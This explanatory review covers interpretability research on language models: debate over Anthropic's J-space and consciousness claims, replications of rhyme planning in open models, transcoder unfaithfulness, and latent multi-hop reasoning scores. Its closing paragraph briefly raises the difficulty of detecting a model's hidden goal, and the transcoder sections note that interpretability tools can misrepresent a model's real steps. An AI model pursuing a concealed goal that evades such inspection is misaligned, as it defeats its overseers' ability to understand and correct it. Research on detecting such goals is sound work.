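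In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considered a rival explanation of two-hop reasoning. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might add a general "Frenchness" to the idea of a capital city and get Paris, without first working out that the country is France. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, and the same could be true of swapping Texas for California. Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely, because Anthropic found that, in the relevant layers, swapping the intermediate fact worked much better than swapping the final answer. If the intermediate fact and the answer were both mostly "Frenchness", the two swaps should work about equally well. In Nanda's own tests on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, they did on some prompts.

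Most of the public argument was about consciousness. The J-space paper distinguishes access consciousness (information being available for reasoning and report) from phenomenal consciousness (subjective experience), and takes no position on how the two are related. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) noted that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times, though Anthropic does not call its models conscious. Axios also said near the top that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, whereas the 2025 articles left their main caveats until near the end.

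This care had limited effect. In *Mind the J-Space*, Ojha expected the public conversation to go straight to "Claude has a mind?" despite the paper's disclaimers. A week after the announcement, *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, remarked that this time the headlines said researchers had found consciousness.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a version of McDermott's complaint in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*. Anthropic had defined the J-space by what Claude is disposed to say, and had dropped the parts of workspace theory that language models don't satisfy, such as separate modules and recurrent loops. Hoel argued that this left little more than the ability to report information. Since a model can be expected to reason with information it can report, Claude could hardly fail the test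 for a workspace, in his view.

Some results are harder to explain away like this. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said that the language was French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The definition of the J-space does not imply this difference. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, also thought the central finding was not predictable, but they saw stronger evidence for a set of widely usable representations than for a single, unified workspace.

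The same four researchers came close to asking whether such states resemble intentions. They suggested, as a possibility to investigate, that a model might use the J-space to deliberate, comparing its options in light of its goals and perhaps reflecting on the goals themselves.

In 2025, Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's research, told Perrigo that people argue over whether models "understand" or merely autocomplete because they lack a good language for asking how models do things. He hoped that more specific claims about mechanism would reduce the polarisation. The expert responses to the J-space paper partly support this. Nanda accepted the main scientific claim but had no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace, which seemed to him the least interesting part of the paper. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, hold that being conscious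 of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so they think the finding bears directly on machine consciousness. Butlin and colleagues accepted much of the same evidence but remained highly uncertain whether Claude experiences anything, a question Anthropic doubted any experiment could settle.

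## Whether the findings hold beyond the chosen examples

Joshua Batson told VentureBeat that planning ahead is "probably happening all over the place". He said he would have guessed this before the research, and called the rhyming example the most compelling evidence so far. Lindsey and colleagues were more careful in the paper, calling their cases a biased sample. Their experiments showed planning in one model, and Batson was guessing at how common it is. Neither the paper nor the interview establishes whether planning extends beyond a line of verse.

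Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic does not release the model's internals. They have instead tested open models, which anyone can download and inspect. These range from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### The planned rhyme in open models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They count a feature as a plan only if it promotes a word that comes later in the text. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next word, change at least one word in between and remove the later word. No feature met these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the team concluded that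 the model had improvised.

The same model did plan when it wrote code. One problem asked it to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which requires a "1" near the end of the command because Python counts from zero. A feature promoting that "1" was active about ten tokens earlier, on the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket early and failed the test. But across 60 problems that it could solve, the model switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

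Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much broader conclusion with a much simpler tool. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added one and a half times the difference at a single token before the model wrote its second line. They tried this on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and almost all of them switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards a different sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

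Maar and colleagues also checked whether the words of the new line led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, and steering made little difference to the rate for most models. The team called implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

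The steering results don't clearly show planning. The intervention that worked in every model changed the last word of the first line, which the next line has to rhyme with. A model that used that word only when it reached the rhyme, without planning ahead, would respond in the same way. The gap-filling test is better evidence, but a short phrase such as "bathed in a golden" may be enough to suggest "light". In Gemma 2 9B, the components that carried most of the rhyme information usually made a difference only towards the end of the line.

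Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders to study Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Under their stricter definition, a model plans only if it represents a later word and that representation causes it both to write the word and to choose earlier words that make it fit.

The first tests used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest usually got "an" right. Suppressing the features for the planned noun made a correct "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold helped models that had failed, including the mid-sized ones, which suggests these had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

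The results were weaker on couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but its attribution graphs showed little planning at the start of a line. Instead, as the model neared the end of the second line, features that track the approaching line end caused it to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. In the larger models, steering the rhyming sound redirected the ending in about 40% of cases. It also changed the words in between, but the new words didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the old ones did. There were some exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen concluded that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in their largest model.

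The two tests measure different things, so this result need not contradict the gap-filling result. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model finished each line, so the model could get the new rhyme from the steering whatever words it was given. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so any hint had to come from the line itself. Their test is more likely to pick up the short, local plans that Hanna and Ameisen also found in a minority of couplets.

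### Whether models use the line break

Steering Claude's planned word worked only at the line break. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) looked for the same site in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They generated 1,200 couplets, had each model rewrite the second lines, and trained probes on the results. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activity. They tested whether a probe could identify the coming rhyme better at the line break than one token later.

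In the Qwen and Llama families, the largest models showed a clear advantage, but those with up to 8 billion parameters did not. Every Gemma 3 model showed an advantage, which grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme.

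The swap had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 27B, where it gave 63% of lines the other rhyme at the most effective layer. Because the test used just five pairs of prompts, the plausible range is wide, from 48% to 78%. The swap did almost nothing in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, even though probes could detect the rhyme there. Those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads (the parts of a layer that copy information between positions), which move the rhyme from that word to the line break.

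*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) came closest to repeating Anthropic's intervention, suppressing features for the natural rhyme and injecting one for another word. It tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, this steering worked at the end of the prompt and not at the line break, the reverse of what Anthropic saw in Claude.

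Jacopin then had the models write whole lines while steering at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word "around", but the injection did not change the rhyme. A typical result, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with the poem's "about". The effect of the intervention faded within a few words, whereas a plan for the rhyme would have to last until the end of the line.

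| Researchers | Models | Effect on the rhyme of changing activity at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Strong |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Clear only in Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | None detected |

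### Size, tools and definitions

Model size explains part of this pattern. Larger models rhyme better, score higher on most measures of planning and do better at choosing "an". Jacopin estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models in that test, and describes the negative result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". But size can't explain all of it, because Llama 3.1 70B does not use the line break and the smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Some feature of particular models' design or training must matter too, but nobody has identified it.

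Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning might encourage planning. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else has already written, so it is penalized little for failing to prepare for a later word. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded for text it has written itself, and it has to continue from its own earlier choices. This is still a hypothesis, though Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in models trained to follow instructions.

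The quality of the transcoder also matters. The public transcoders Jacopin used have 10 to 2,000 times fewer features than Anthropic's and may lack features for planned words. The steering effect varied in size more than a millionfold between set-ups, which Jacopin attributes to the transcoders rather than the models. In one case, injecting a different feature increased the effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. Jacopin also selected features by the words they promote, which favours features that act just before a word appears. Anthropic worked backwards from a finished rhyme, which is better suited to finding plans.

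To rule out the transcoder as the cause, Jacopin also tested Gemma 2 2B without one, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the last word before it. Jacopin replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from the other poem. The model then produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%, so a hidden plan at the line break is unlikely in that model, even if the transcoder missed something.

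Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the teams define planning. All of them could agree that the end of the first line influences the rhyme in the second. Maar and colleagues count this as planning if the influence also reaches the words in between, even when the model has settled only on a sound. Nainani and colleagues require the model to have settled on a particular word. Jacopin considers it an open question how small a model can be and still show Anthropic's full result, including features for the planned word at the line break.

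Two of these papers are not fully independent of Anthropic's original paper, which Emmanuel Ameisen and Callum McDougall both helped write. The overlap doesn't seem to have determined the results, since McDougall's team called planning universal while Ameisen found little of it in couplets.

If looking one or two words ahead counts as planning, the evidence supports Batson's guess about how common it is. In all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, steering towards a different answer changed the choice between "a" and "an" before the model reached the noun. Writing a whole line towards a chosen word seems much rarer in open models. None of these teams measured how often the largest commercial models do it.

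### Whether the graph shows the model's real steps

Two-hop reasoning is harder to test from the outside because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together so often that it can answer without working out the year. The team therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. That filter would exclude the Dallas question, since many texts mention both Dallas and Austin.

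Anthropic instead looked for the Texas step inside the model, but attribution graphs carry a risk that Lindsey and colleagues call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". A graph may show a chain of steps that doesn't exist in Claude, because training rewards a transcoder for reproducing the network's output with few active features, not for computing it in the same way. Researchers demonstrated this on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its work, using a toy model that computes absolute values. The transcoder could diverge from the mechanism it was supposed to copy.

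*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* makes a more specific criticism of the kind of transcoder that Anthropic used. It describes a tiny hand-built network that takes two pairs of inputs and checks whether the inputs differ within both pairs. The first layer compares the inputs in each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output perfectly without using any features in the second layer, in effect replacing a two-step calculation with a table of answers.

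Cross-layer transcoders tend to skip steps because training penalises active features. A feature in an early layer can write directly to every later layer, which incurs a much smaller penalty than activating further features along the way. The researchers saw signs of the same bias in Gemma 2 2B. Nearly all the influence on the model's answers appeared to come from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder, while it appeared fairly evenly spread across the layers when they used a separate transcoder for each one.

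The two kinds of transcoder also produced different explanations of how Gemma completes a well-known software licence. The cross-layer version suggested pure memorisation, while the other suggested that the model mostly used general grammar, with a small correction from memory. The authors acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be right, since nobody knows the true mechanism. One commenter thought the toy example would be more convincing if the transcoder gave wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

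This bias tends to hide intermediate steps, so it does little to weaken Anthropic's evidence for the Texas step, though it makes it harder to judge how much Claude relies on the shortcut. Hanna and Ameisen also note that earlier work on another model, Gemma 2 2B, found a mechanism for multi-step questions that looks much like Claude's.

### How reliably models combine facts

A model that can combine two facts may not do so reliably. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that models often fail a two-step question even when they can answer each step separately. Sometimes a model retrieves the intermediate fact but its later layers do not use it. The Dallas prompt would be a case in which Claude's later layers did use it.

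*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts to rule out memorised answers. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, which no shortcut from the training data can explain. This is strong evidence that models can combine facts internally, but not reliably.

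Newer models are much better at latent multi-step reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. Greenblatt chose questions for which memorisation was unlikely to help and guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

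| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. It raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's written reasoning and had to count any answer that included it as wrong. Progress is uneven, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5.

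Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in Anthropic's paper, did very badly on Greenblatt's two-step questions, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate steps internally. The most likely explanation is that Dallas and Texas are an unusually easy pair. Greenblatt deliberately left out steps so familiar that a model can take them almost as it reads the words, such as from "17th US president" to Andrew Johnson. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt used better-known facts. Haiku may well combine facts routinely when the links are this familiar, but Anthropic's example is weak evidence about harder ones.

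Part of the difficulty is recalling the facts. When Greenblatt supplied tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Much smaller models struggle even when given the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. It then gave the models three people's birth years, linked three more people to those years and asked when one of the second group was born. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

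### Longer tasks

There is much less evidence about longer tasks. In Greenblatt's tests, every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions that relied on its own knowledge.

The longest apparent example of planning comes from Nainani and colleagues. Gemma 2 2B was writing a formula that contains a "2", and the researchers traced the plan for that digit to a feature on the word "find", more than 150 tokens earlier. The feature met their definition, but it was in the first layer and near the start of the prompt, where the model can hardly have worked out the formula yet. Suppressing it may have disturbed the model's reading of the task. The sorting example, where the plan spans about ten tokens, is more convincing.

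Tracing a longer plan would also require a different method. In the rhyme experiments, researchers start from a single word and work backwards to its causes, but a hidden goal may never produce a single word that reveals it. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a pattern of activity that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request. They note that few researchers have tried this and that it would need public transcoders, which are scarce for large models.
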